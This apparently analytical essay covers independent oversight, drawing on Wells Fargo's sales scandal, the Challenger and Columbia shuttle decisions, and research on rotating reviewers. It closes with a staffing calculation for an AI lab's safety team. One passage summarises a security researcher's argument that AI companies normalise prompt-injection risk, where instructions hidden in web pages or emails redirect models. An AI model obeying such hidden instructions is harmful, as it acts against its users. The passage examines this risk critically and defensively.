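Loughlin worried about sales pressure as early as 2012 and raised it repeatedly. But he had no power to order the division to change, and he depended on Russ Anderson for much of his information. In his own review of 2013 he wrote, "I should have pushed harder." The number of dismissals in April 2014 surprised him, but he became more optimistic during the year. In February 2015 the bank's report to the board lowered the risk rating from "High" to "Medium". Three months later the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

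The chief operational risk officer, another central officer, knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year and thought the number low and stable for a division of that size. The directors found that control staff generally treated the misconduct as a tolerable number of minor infractions. This looks like normalised deviance, and it affected people who worked well outside the retail division and did not report to Tolstedt.

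Some of the strongest objections came from inside the business. Senior regional leaders, who were closer to the sales floor than any risk officer, complained for years that the goals were unrealistic and led to sales that customers did not want. Lisa Stevens, who led the bank's West Coast regions, took her concerns to Loughlin in 2012, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. These managers fit Packer's account of loyal dissent.

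Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, objected from outside the division. In November 2013 he asked Russ Anderson whether they really needed a monthly report "to tell us we have a systemic issue". Distance from the business therefore doesn't distinguish the people who objected from those who did not.

One change at Wells Fargo comes close to testing the effect of the reporting line. In autumn 2013 the bank moved Russ Anderson's dotted line from the chief operational risk officer to Loughlin, who was more senior. Loughlin said Russ Anderson's openness improved afterwards but "was never satisfactory". It is hard to attribute the improvement to the new reporting line, because the Los Angeles Times began writing about the bank's sales practices at about the same time. Russ Anderson also still reported directly to Tolstedt.

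### How the case against Russ Anderson ended

The bank dismissed Russ Anderson for cause in February 2017. In January 2020 the OCC brought charges, seeking a $5 million penalty and a ban from banking. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative law judge recommended a $10 million penalty. Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC, imposed that penalty and the ban on 14 January 2025.

Hsu found that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the sales goals, set up effective controls or escalate known risks, and that she had misled examiners in 2015. The bank's policy required group risk officers to provide "credible challenge", including by raising concerns with their division's managers, which meant she had to challenge the executive she reported to. She accepted that this was her duty.

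She argued that she had challenged the goals in conversation, that the bank had made them reasonable by lowering them from about 2012, and that she had no power to set them. She also said that misconduct was a problem only in certain "hotspots", and that she could not have obstructed the examination because she believed the OCC already had the number of dismissals. Hsu replied that no record supported her account of the conversations, and that an officer must answer examiners' questions fully whatever they may already know.

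Part of her testimony bears on whether closeness kept her from noticing the problem or from raising it. She said she had never told Tolstedt or Loughlin that the goals needed to change, because she did not believe the goals were causing misconduct. But in an October 2013 email she wrote that she did not "get" the goal for savings accounts and that her own family had only one such account. She had at least noticed that one of the goals made little sense for customers, though it is harder to tell whether she connected such goals with the fraud.

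The OCC settled with Russ Anderson on 22 October 2025. The consent order replaced the January orders, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025), so none of Hsu's findings now stands as a ruling against her. She agreed to drop her appeal to a federal court and paid nothing. She may work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the consent order.

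After the settlement, the OCC told Banking Dive that each of its actions was "warranted and fully supported". Russ Anderson told American Banker that the OCC's demand had risen from $5 million to $10 million and ended at zero, which "tells you everything you need to know". She maintains that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks, and points out that 5,300 dismissals over five years came to less than one per branch per year. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge, guessed that the OCC had settled because it did not expect the appeal courts to support it.

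The settlement did not establish whether the charges were true. Together, the directors' report, the emails and her own testimony are fairly strong evidence that she played down the problem, but weaker evidence that she did so knowingly. The OCC also brought a case against Loughlin, even though he worked outside the division, and he agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle it.

### The 1.5 line

Many banks now call their in-business risk units the "1.5 line" or "line 1B". A Finextra blog post defines line 1A as the managers responsible for a control, and line 1B as people in the same organisation whose team has risk management as a main job. In a bank's card business, for instance, the manager of a payments team would be in line 1A, and a specialist who tests whether that team's fraud checks work would be in line 1B.

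Banks built these teams largely because supervisors wanted the first line to take more responsibility for its own risks. Oliver Wyman's *Making banking’s first line simple, nimble, and AI-powered* attributes their growth to rising expectations about non-financial risks, such as fraud and misconduct. Treliant's *Midsize Banks Face Pressure to Complete 3LOD Model* (2024) reports that American regulators were pressing midsize banks to move risk assessments and similar safeguards into their business units, so that second-line staff would oversee this work instead of doing it.

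Some banks say the 1.5 line responds faster to risk, but supervisors are "still divided", according to Risk.net's *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*. One worry, described in 1LoD's conference summary *More work for the 3 lines of defence*, is that these teams can dilute the role of the first line's own supervisors. For example, a branch manager may treat misconduct as the responsibility of a nearby control team.

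Both camps want the business to be responsible for its own risks, but they disagree about whether a team of specialists makes managers take more responsibility or gives them someone to pass it to. The answer probably depends on what the team does. Managers stay in charge of a control if a specialist shows them how to test it, but not if the specialist runs every test and signs every form.

The 1.5 line also changes what second-line staff see. Slides from ICAEW, the English accountancy body, suggest that an effective 1.5 line lets them do fewer detailed tests and spend more time assessing the first line's results. This avoids duplicated work, but if the in-business team plays down a problem, second-line staff may have little other evidence of it. Loughlin was in roughly that position.

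Banks also complained to Risk.net that placing controllers in the first line had been expensive and left it top-heavy. HSBC responded by defining five roles across the first two lines and assigning them by the process a person oversees instead of the division they sit in. This clarifies who is responsible for what, but it does not settle who decides a risk manager's pay.

Banks have also moved in opposite directions. Wells Fargo transferred 4,100 risk employees from its business units to the central risk function in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Lloyds, by contrast, announced a cut of 150 jobs in its risk function after complaints that the function had acted as a "blocker", according to Risk.net's *Between the lines*. Such complaints are ambiguous, because a risk function may need to block some things to do its job.

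### When closeness helped and when it hurt

A risk manager inside a business is well placed to correct problems that the business wants to fix once warned, but badly placed to oppose its aims. The portfolio managers at JP Morgan's private bank were not attached to a concentration that had built up by accident. Wells Fargo's retail division was willing to catch individual employees who cheated, but its risk managers had little success against the sales goals, because the head of the division saw those goals as the source of its success.

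Someone outside the unit has to challenge its aims, and that person needs independent information and the power to act on it. Loughlin had little of either at first. By April 2014 he had the most important number, but he still had to rely on persuasion, and he came to accept the division's assurances. The Wells Fargo directors concluded that a strong central risk function manages risk best. Their own evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because two of the bank's most senior central risk officers also underestimated the problem.

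A bank could keep risk managers in the business units but let the central risk function decide their pay and whether to dismiss them. It could also send raw figures on complaints and dismissals directly to the central function, so that no divisional officer can soften them. Wells Fargo did neither while Russ Anderson was in post, so her case cannot show whether these two changes would have been enough.

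## NASA: normalised deviance and an independent technical authority

NASA's safety staff, like the risk officers in Wells Fargo's divisions, depended on the managers they were supposed to check. The agency lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. After the second accident, besides a new reporting line, investigators wanted NASA to take the power to waive technical requirements away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

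### What the seals were for

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in steel segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, rising pressure was meant to push the first ring into the gap before hot gas could escape, and the second ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded the rings from heat, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them.

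The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the problem to a 1977 test. Engineers had expected pressure to close the joint, but it opened slightly, which could leave the rings with too little to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the effect was minor. NASA kept the design but used larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the fit.

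### How each flight widened the limit

Vaughan describes normalised deviance as a five-step cycle in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision. Engineers see a sign of danger, formally acknowledge it, review the evidence and formally accept the risk, and then the shuttle flies. The damage they accepted becomes the standard for the next review.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
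| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in several joints and heated a second ring | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
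| April 1985 | A first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring also eroded | Imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

In December 1982 NASA reclassified the main booster joints as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. The ring therefore no longer counted as the backup that NASA's rules required, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983. Many of them still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases, and much of the paperwork kept the old classification.

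One cause of the damage was a safety check before each flight, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings to test for leaks. At higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the main joints. After the test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, more than half of flights did. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the link, but kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable test of the seal.

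In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why this record did not cause alarm. Some signals were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak because they came from unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

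### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted about 26°F (-3°C) for the launch the next morning. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rings would be too stiff to seal in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who knew the joint best, compared sealing it with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

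Managers at Marshall attacked the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's team then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection.

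Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument, because Marshall's shuttle manager decided not to tell them.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That night the participants looked at temperature only for flights with damage, and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

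### Following the rules as the group read them

Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed the rules as their group had come to interpret them. She said in Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* that they believed that if they "followed all the rules, it would be safe to fly". A waiver was an official procedure with forms and signatures, and each one made the next seem normal.

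The launch constraint of 1985 is a good example. NASA's definition of a constraint allowed a flight if engineers had sufficient reason to think the problem would not recur, though an outsider would probably take the phrase to mean that the shuttle must stay on the ground. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, testified that a constraint meant he had to "address" the damage at the next review and show that it was within past experience. This was easy to show because past experience already included a good deal of damage.

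The Rogers Commission judged the same history more harshly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard. According to NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, the Commission charged that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan replied that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced those involved that it was safe to fly (reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

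These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Feynman criticised the logic of the decisions, and Vaughan explained why it seemed sound to the people who made them. But those people's sincerity does not excuse their analysis. In 1984 they relied on a safety margin of about 5%, the gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches, and the damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum.

NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell the next level of management about any launch constraint, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not. This also counts against the stronger claim that "no rules were broken", which Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* draws from Vaughan's book. Confusion may explain some of the failure to report, since the reporting rules were scattered over many documents and people disagreed about which applied.

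Not everyone came to accept the damage. Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a July 1985 memo. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors. He answered "Unfortunately, not to the right people" when the Commission asked if he had said so.

Boisjoly's case still partly supports Vaughan. He described the earlier policy of flying on as "mistakenly accepted", and testified that he had been comfortable with flights in normal temperatures. Normalised deviance therefore explains the slow drift up to 1985 fairly well. On the last night, however, the engineers noticed the danger and objected, but they did not prevail because managers with more authority demanded proof that the joint would fail.

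### A safety staff that nobody mentioned

After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the telephone conference. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety staff answered to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. The chief engineer at headquarters, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

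NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. Several safety offices then lost staff or functions while flights became more frequent. No one analysed the trend in O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, said his staff had the figures and that, properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

Dependence on the programme does not explain everything. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, himself proposed a change that ended Marshall's duty to report most flight safety problems to Johnson. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

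The Commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the head of the office never received direct authority over safety work at the space centres. The centres' safety offices still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it.

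By 2003 each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from its centre. One official at Johnson Space Center held four roles, representing the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was supposed to independently assess his own activities. Hiring an outsider to lead the safety office had not made oversight independent, because the programmes still controlled safety funding.

### The foam strikes on Columbia

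From the first shuttle flight in 1981, pieces of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The designers had expected some tile damage and budgeted for repairs, so engineers treated the foam as a maintenance problem for 22 years.

In January 2003, launch videos showed foam hitting Columbia in a way nobody had seen before. The engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had decided long before any analysis began that the damage could be repaired after landing, and they did not authorise the pictures. Columbia broke up during re-entry. A few days later, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam, said, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that it had caused the accident.

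Vaughan found that engineers' worries about the O-rings had left a trail of memos, but that there was no such trail about foam in the years before Columbia's last flight. This makes the foam a clearer case of normalised deviance, because it had largely stopped looking like a danger.

It also suggests that better incentives would not have been enough. After Challenger, NASA brought astronauts into management and had them join the final review and sign the launch authorisation. Few reviewers have a stronger reason to object to a dangerous flight, although astronauts also want to fly. Even with astronauts in the review, launches continued despite the foam.

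The Board agreed with Vaughan's explanation, but its agreement was not an independent test, because she worked on the Board's staff and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents.

### Who may grant a waiver

Before Challenger, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, waived it, and was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The Board proposed splitting those jobs by having an independent technical authority set the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with eroded seals would have to persuade engineers who gained nothing from an early launch.

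An independent technical authority differs from an ordinary safety office, which comments on decisions that programme managers make. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that safety staff often had to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's analysis and arguing against people with more information. With a separate budget, the authority could also run its own tests, which NASA's safety staff had been unable to do.

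The Board took the idea mainly from the US Navy. The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, began two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Its programme managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from the organisation with authority over that requirement. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme divides authority in a similar way, and by 2003 its reactors had run for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets.

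These records are impressive, but the Board chose organisations that were already known for safety. Those organisations also trained their people rigorously, and the director of the nuclear programme served for at least eight years. The Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets. The comparison shows that a technical authority can work well in a careful organisation, but not how much it would improve a less careful one. Power over waivers helps only if whoever holds it sees a reason to refuse one. At Credit Suisse, a risk department with a veto still discounted repeated breaches of its limits.

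NASA was slow to adopt the Board's proposal. It began designing a new safety centre before the Board's report came out, then learned that the centre was not the independent authority the Board had in mind. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center opened anyway and had a useful task, which was to re-examine recurring faults that engineers had judged harmless. In about 2005, NASA was still working on a separate technical authority. Vaughan reported at the time that this authority was controversial inside the agency, did not match staff members' ideas of who should be accountable, and was hard to fit into existing operations.

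Vaughan also doubted whether a new structure could withstand the same pressures. NASA had strengthened its safety staff after Challenger and then cut them again when its budget shrank. After Columbia, it still had too little money for its goals, and the space station relied on shuttle flights.

NASA later divided technical authority among three groups, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The shuttle flew 22 more missions between 2005 and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. That is weak evidence for the reforms, because even at the earlier rate of two fatal accidents in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

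### Did it matter where the reviewers came from?

Both inquiries attributed the safety staff's weakness mainly to their reporting lines, funding and numbers, not to their earlier careers. The people who objected to the O-rings provide some evidence about whether career background matters, but there were only a few of them.

The earliest objections came from inside NASA, from Ray and his branch chief at Marshall. In February 1979 Ray took the test results to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one, Precision Rubber Products, quickly suggested that the joint design relied too heavily on the ring and that NASA should consider another type of seal. They knew a great deal about seals and had no stake in the shuttle's design, but they had no say in the decision.

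Ebeling started in hydraulics, where, he testified, O-rings were "very sacred". When he moved into solid rockets, he found a different attitude across the whole industry. Vaughan expects newcomers either to accept what they find or to object at first and go along once they learn that "this is the way we do it here". Ebeling kept his original view of O-rings for nearly 25 years but did not press it on anyone who could stop the launches, so fitting in seems to have affected what he was willing to say more than what he believed.

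Outsiders without specialist knowledge contributed less. The safety staff at Johnson were somewhat removed from the booster project but lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and most of its members came from outside NASA. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the details of the booster joint.

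Ray, Ebeling and the manufacturers all understood seals, and they judged the joint by standards from outside the shuttle programme. In one memo he drafted, Ray complained that the joint made the ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice. An insider can apply outside standards just as well as an outsider if they keep returning to the original standard. A technical authority could make this easier by requiring each waiver request to start from the written requirement rather than the last flight.

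### Rehberger's comparison with AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to companies that build products on large language models (*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Embrace The Red, 2025). These models do not follow instructions reliably, and an attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model will read (prompt injection). Rehberger argues that companies still let models take consequential actions with less and less human supervision, because nothing went wrong last time. He writes that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison's 2025 post of the same title).

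The parallel with the shuttle's O-rings is reasonable, but the AI case is worse because attackers, unlike cold weather, look for weaknesses. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody has yet found it worthwhile to attack.

The essay, though, is weaker evidence than its title suggests. Releasing products with known vulnerabilities shows that companies are accepting a risk, but not that their staff have stopped seeing it as one. A company that fully understood the danger might release the same product to keep up with its competitors, which would be the kind of deliberate gamble that Vaughan argued did not happen at NASA. Distinguishing normalised deviance from a deliberate gamble would require a company's internal records over several releases, showing what limit it first set, who approved each exception, and whether reviewers compared the latest exception with the original limit or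 only with the previous exception.

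## Rotation and cooling-off periods

Someone who has approved a series of exceptions, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings, will find it hard to question the next one. Rotation moves reviewers to a new unit or client after a fixed time, so the next exception goes to someone who approved none of the earlier ones. It also limits how close reviewers can get to the people they check, and reviewers know that a successor will soon see their work.

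Cooling-off periods can apply before or after someone works as a reviewer. Making people wait before they review their old unit keeps them from judging their own recent decisions and gives loyalties time to fade. If reviewers must also wait before joining a unit they have checked, a job there becomes less attractive, and they have less reason to go easy on the unit in the hope of being hired. Neither rotation nor a cooling-off period changes the reporting line. A risk officer who moves to a new division every three years, but always reports to the head of that division, still depends on the people she checks.

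### Why loan officers hide bad news

The most careful study of rotation examines lending at the Argentine arm of a multinational bank. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies. The figures below come from this working paper; the Journal of Finance published a later version in 2010.

Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated its risk every month. The officers belonged to the first line, but they had the same difficulty as a homegrown reviewer assessing her own past decisions. The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years.

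When an officer reports that a borrower is in trouble, the bank can draw two conclusions. She may have lent badly, but she was alert enough to notice. In the model that Hertzberg and colleagues use, a skilled officer's loan turns out well with probability *p*, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − *p*. If a loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q* and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. Suppose the bank starts out thinking that an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. After she reports a bad loan, its estimate becomes:

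chance she is skilled = (1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is below one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*, so reporting hurts her reputation. The table shows a simplified version with invented values, *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.65. In this version, the bank expects officers to report what they notice, and the borrower's prospects do not change.

| What happens after the officer notices a bad loan | Bank's estimate that she is skilled |
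| --- | --- |
| She reports it | 44% |
| She keeps quiet and no successor is due | 52% |
| She keeps quiet and her successor reports it | 19% |
| She keeps quiet and her successor misses it | 59% |

A loan officer who knows of a problem with a loan she made does better by keeping quiet if no successor is due. If a successor is about to take over and has an even chance of finding the problem, the officer does better by reporting it, because silence would leave the bank's estimate of her at 39% on average. The successor did not make the loan, and finding the problem raises the bank's estimate of her to 65%, so she has no reason to hide it.

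### What happened in the third year

The officers behaved much as the model predicts. Their ratings became too optimistic over the first two years. Hertzberg and colleagues compared companies rated 1, the safest grade, with companies rated 2, allowing for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

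Banks often reassign a loan when it goes wrong, so simply comparing ratings before and after a change of officer would have been misleading. The three-year rule avoids this problem because its timing depends only on when the officer took on the company. Of the officer-company pairings that lasted 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months.

Several checks support the conclusion that the expected handover caused the change. A public credit registry recorded other banks' ratings of the same company in the same month, so a real decline in its finances would have appeared there too. Officers who ended up keeping their companies had also become more candid before the expected handover, so the threat of a successor was enough. A computer-generated rating, based on accounts and repayment records, showed no such pattern. The officers were apparently collecting information as usual and holding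 some of it back.

Officers had good reason to report problems before a successor took over. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies, but the reduction was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate, if her successor exposed the problem. New officers faced no penalty for reporting bad news. Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, did not change their ratings as a handover approached, presumably because their reputations were already settled.

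The extra candour helped the bank tell good borrowers from bad ones, and it lent more as a result. But it still had poor-quality ratings for much of each three-year cycle. Hertzberg and colleagues could not say whether two years or five would have been better, because they observed only the three-year rule.

Rotation made these officers more likely to raise problems they had already noticed. The study provides less evidence about whether rotation reduces normalised deviance, because a successor from the same department, trained in the same habits, might accept the same breaches.

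### When a successor cannot check the work

Rotation did harm at an Indian state-owned bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. Officers relied on their own judgement of a farmer's honesty and circumstances, and their successors had few records to check it against. Loans made in an officer's last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, and those made in the last month were 22% more likely.

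Bhowal and colleagues attribute this mainly to officers making less effort. If a loan fails after the handover, the bank cannot tell whether the first officer chose the borrower badly or the second neglected the loan. Loans that were due to be handed over but never were also performed worse, which suggests that the outgoing officer's careless selection, and not just disruption, was to blame.

The same officers were more careful where a record existed. Towards the end of a posting they became less likely to lend to farmers who had previously defaulted on a loan from the bank, since a successor could look up the default. An organisation that rotates its reviewers therefore needs them to write down what they tested, what they found and why they accepted it.

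### Audit partners

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years, though the accounting firm may stay. The usual argument for the rule is that a new partner takes a fresh look at the accounts.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz found little sign of this benefit in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They used data from the US audit regulator that covered about 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and it did not noticeably improve under a new partner. After a change, audit firms spent more hours on the audit and charged lower fees.

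The results may differ from those for loan officers because the successors had different incentives to find fault. A new loan officer improved her reputation by exposing a bad loan, whereas a new audit partner who finds an old error embarrasses her own firm, which signed the earlier accounts. The rule may also keep partners honest throughout their five years. All the partners faced the limit, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved without one.

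Planning seems to limit the damage from changing audit partners. Firms had the next partner "shadow" the audit before taking over, and an earlier version of the study (2017) found that changes ahead of schedule were more disruptive than mandatory ones.

### Nuclear and bank inspectors

There is better evidence of the drawbacks of rotating inspectors than of the benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants, and its policy in the early 1980s was to move them every five years. Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised this policy in *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983). An inspector needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully, and experienced inspectors might resign to avoid moving. The NRC believed that its inspectors had generally stayed objective, though it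 had few ways of measuring this.

The NRC then revised its policy and specified other ways to assess objectivity. By December 2022, it allowed inspectors to stay at one plant for up to seven years and discouraged them from joining social activities that involved plant employees (NRC, 2022). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a separate US body, now has no time limit but still struggles to recruit people for its sites, so rotation is not the only reason such posts are hard to fill.

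Losing many experienced inspectors at once is worse. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* describes how a regional supervisor of American savings institutions lost much of its senior staff in the 1980s. The effects lasted at least two years, and in 1986 federal officials had to send in 250 people from across the country to catch up on examinations.

American bank supervisors disagree about who should rotate. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, rotates its lead examiners but not the case managers who oversee their work from regional offices. Examiners told GAO that managers had sometimes changed their findings without consulting them, and that some case managers had held possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers for its largest banks, as the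 Federal Reserve and the OCC do with people in similar roles every five years. The FDIC replied that case managers are a safeguard against examiners who grow too close to a bank, and that the other two agencies have no equivalent post. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

GAO based its case on interviews and did not measure whether rotation makes supervisors tougher. The evidence that a reviewer's organisation matters is firmer. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks on a fixed timetable. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares their ratings of the same banks and reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Rotating examiners within the more lenient agency would have left most of that difference in place.

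### Are regulators softer before they join industry?

Research on regulators who leave for industry is mixed on how the prospect of their next job affects their work. *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, through 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit the idea that lawyers who want a private job fight harder to show their skill, but there was also some evidence that lawyers went easy on the other side to win favour.

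Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found more leniency. They studied section 207(c) of the US criminal code, which bars senior federal employees from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving, but only if their basic salary is above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). In 33 agencies, an unusual number of staff earned just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that about half the staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up $6,400 a year in pay on average to avoid the ban.

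The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013. After it lost the exemption, its lawyers above the threshold, who now had less to gain from leaving, increased their enforcement work. This is stronger evidence about incentives than the study of trial lawyers, because able and energetic lawyers may both win cases and attract job offers even if the prospect of a job doesn't affect how they work.

The two findings may also reflect different kinds of work. A law firm can see who performs well in a public trial, but nobody outside a regulator sees an investigation it decides not to open. Most internal oversight is closer to the unopened investigation, as was the work of the auditors on temporary postings who expected to become managers.

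A longer ban might achieve little. In a model Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending it to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%, partly because staff could still keep their salaries below the threshold. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should vary with the agency and the role a person takes next.

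### Old loyalties after a change of job

*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) looked at movement the other way, from industry into the SEC. An SEC accountant who used to work for Deloitte, for example, was less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte had audited them. These accountants had no financial stake in the companies they reviewed and no continuing relationship with them, according to *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Texas McCombs' summary of the research.

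This is unusually direct evidence that where a reviewer came from matters in itself. The reviewers may have trusted their old firm's methods too readily, which would affect what they noticed more than what they were willing to raise. The bias faded only over several years in the job. In Texas McCombs' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, Kubic suggests that a gap of more than one year could improve reviews, and notes that the American Accounting Association uses a five-year gap for reviewing work from one's former institution. Toynbee points out that a longer gap would be hard for an agency that has few staff and needs the practical knowledge people bring from industry.

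### The current rules

Most cooling-off rules last one year. The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, presume that internal auditors' objectivity is impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. Auditors may review other parts of the business immediately.

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent position worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The SEC's rules extend this to other people who oversee financial reporting, such as the treasurer. An auditor may still take such a job, but the firm then loses the client, so it has a reason to discourage the move.

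A US bank examiner who led the oversight of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The Basel Committee's draft bars a bank's own risk staff from overseeing activities they once ran but otherwise sets no cooling-off period for them, so a bank could still move its head of risk straight into running a division, as HBOS did.

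A 12-month gap works reasonably well at keeping people from reviewing their own recent work. But if loyalties fade as slowly as they did at the SEC, 12 months is too short to remove them.

### What the rules would cost an AI lab

Suppose a lab has 300 safety staff, all of whom review models or the safeguards around them, and moves each reviewer to a new area every three years. Then 100 people change area each year. Suppose also that they take as long to learn a new area as nuclear inspectors take to learn a plant, and on average do half a trained reviewer's work while they learn.

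| | One year to learn | Two years to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers still learning at any time | 100 | 200 |
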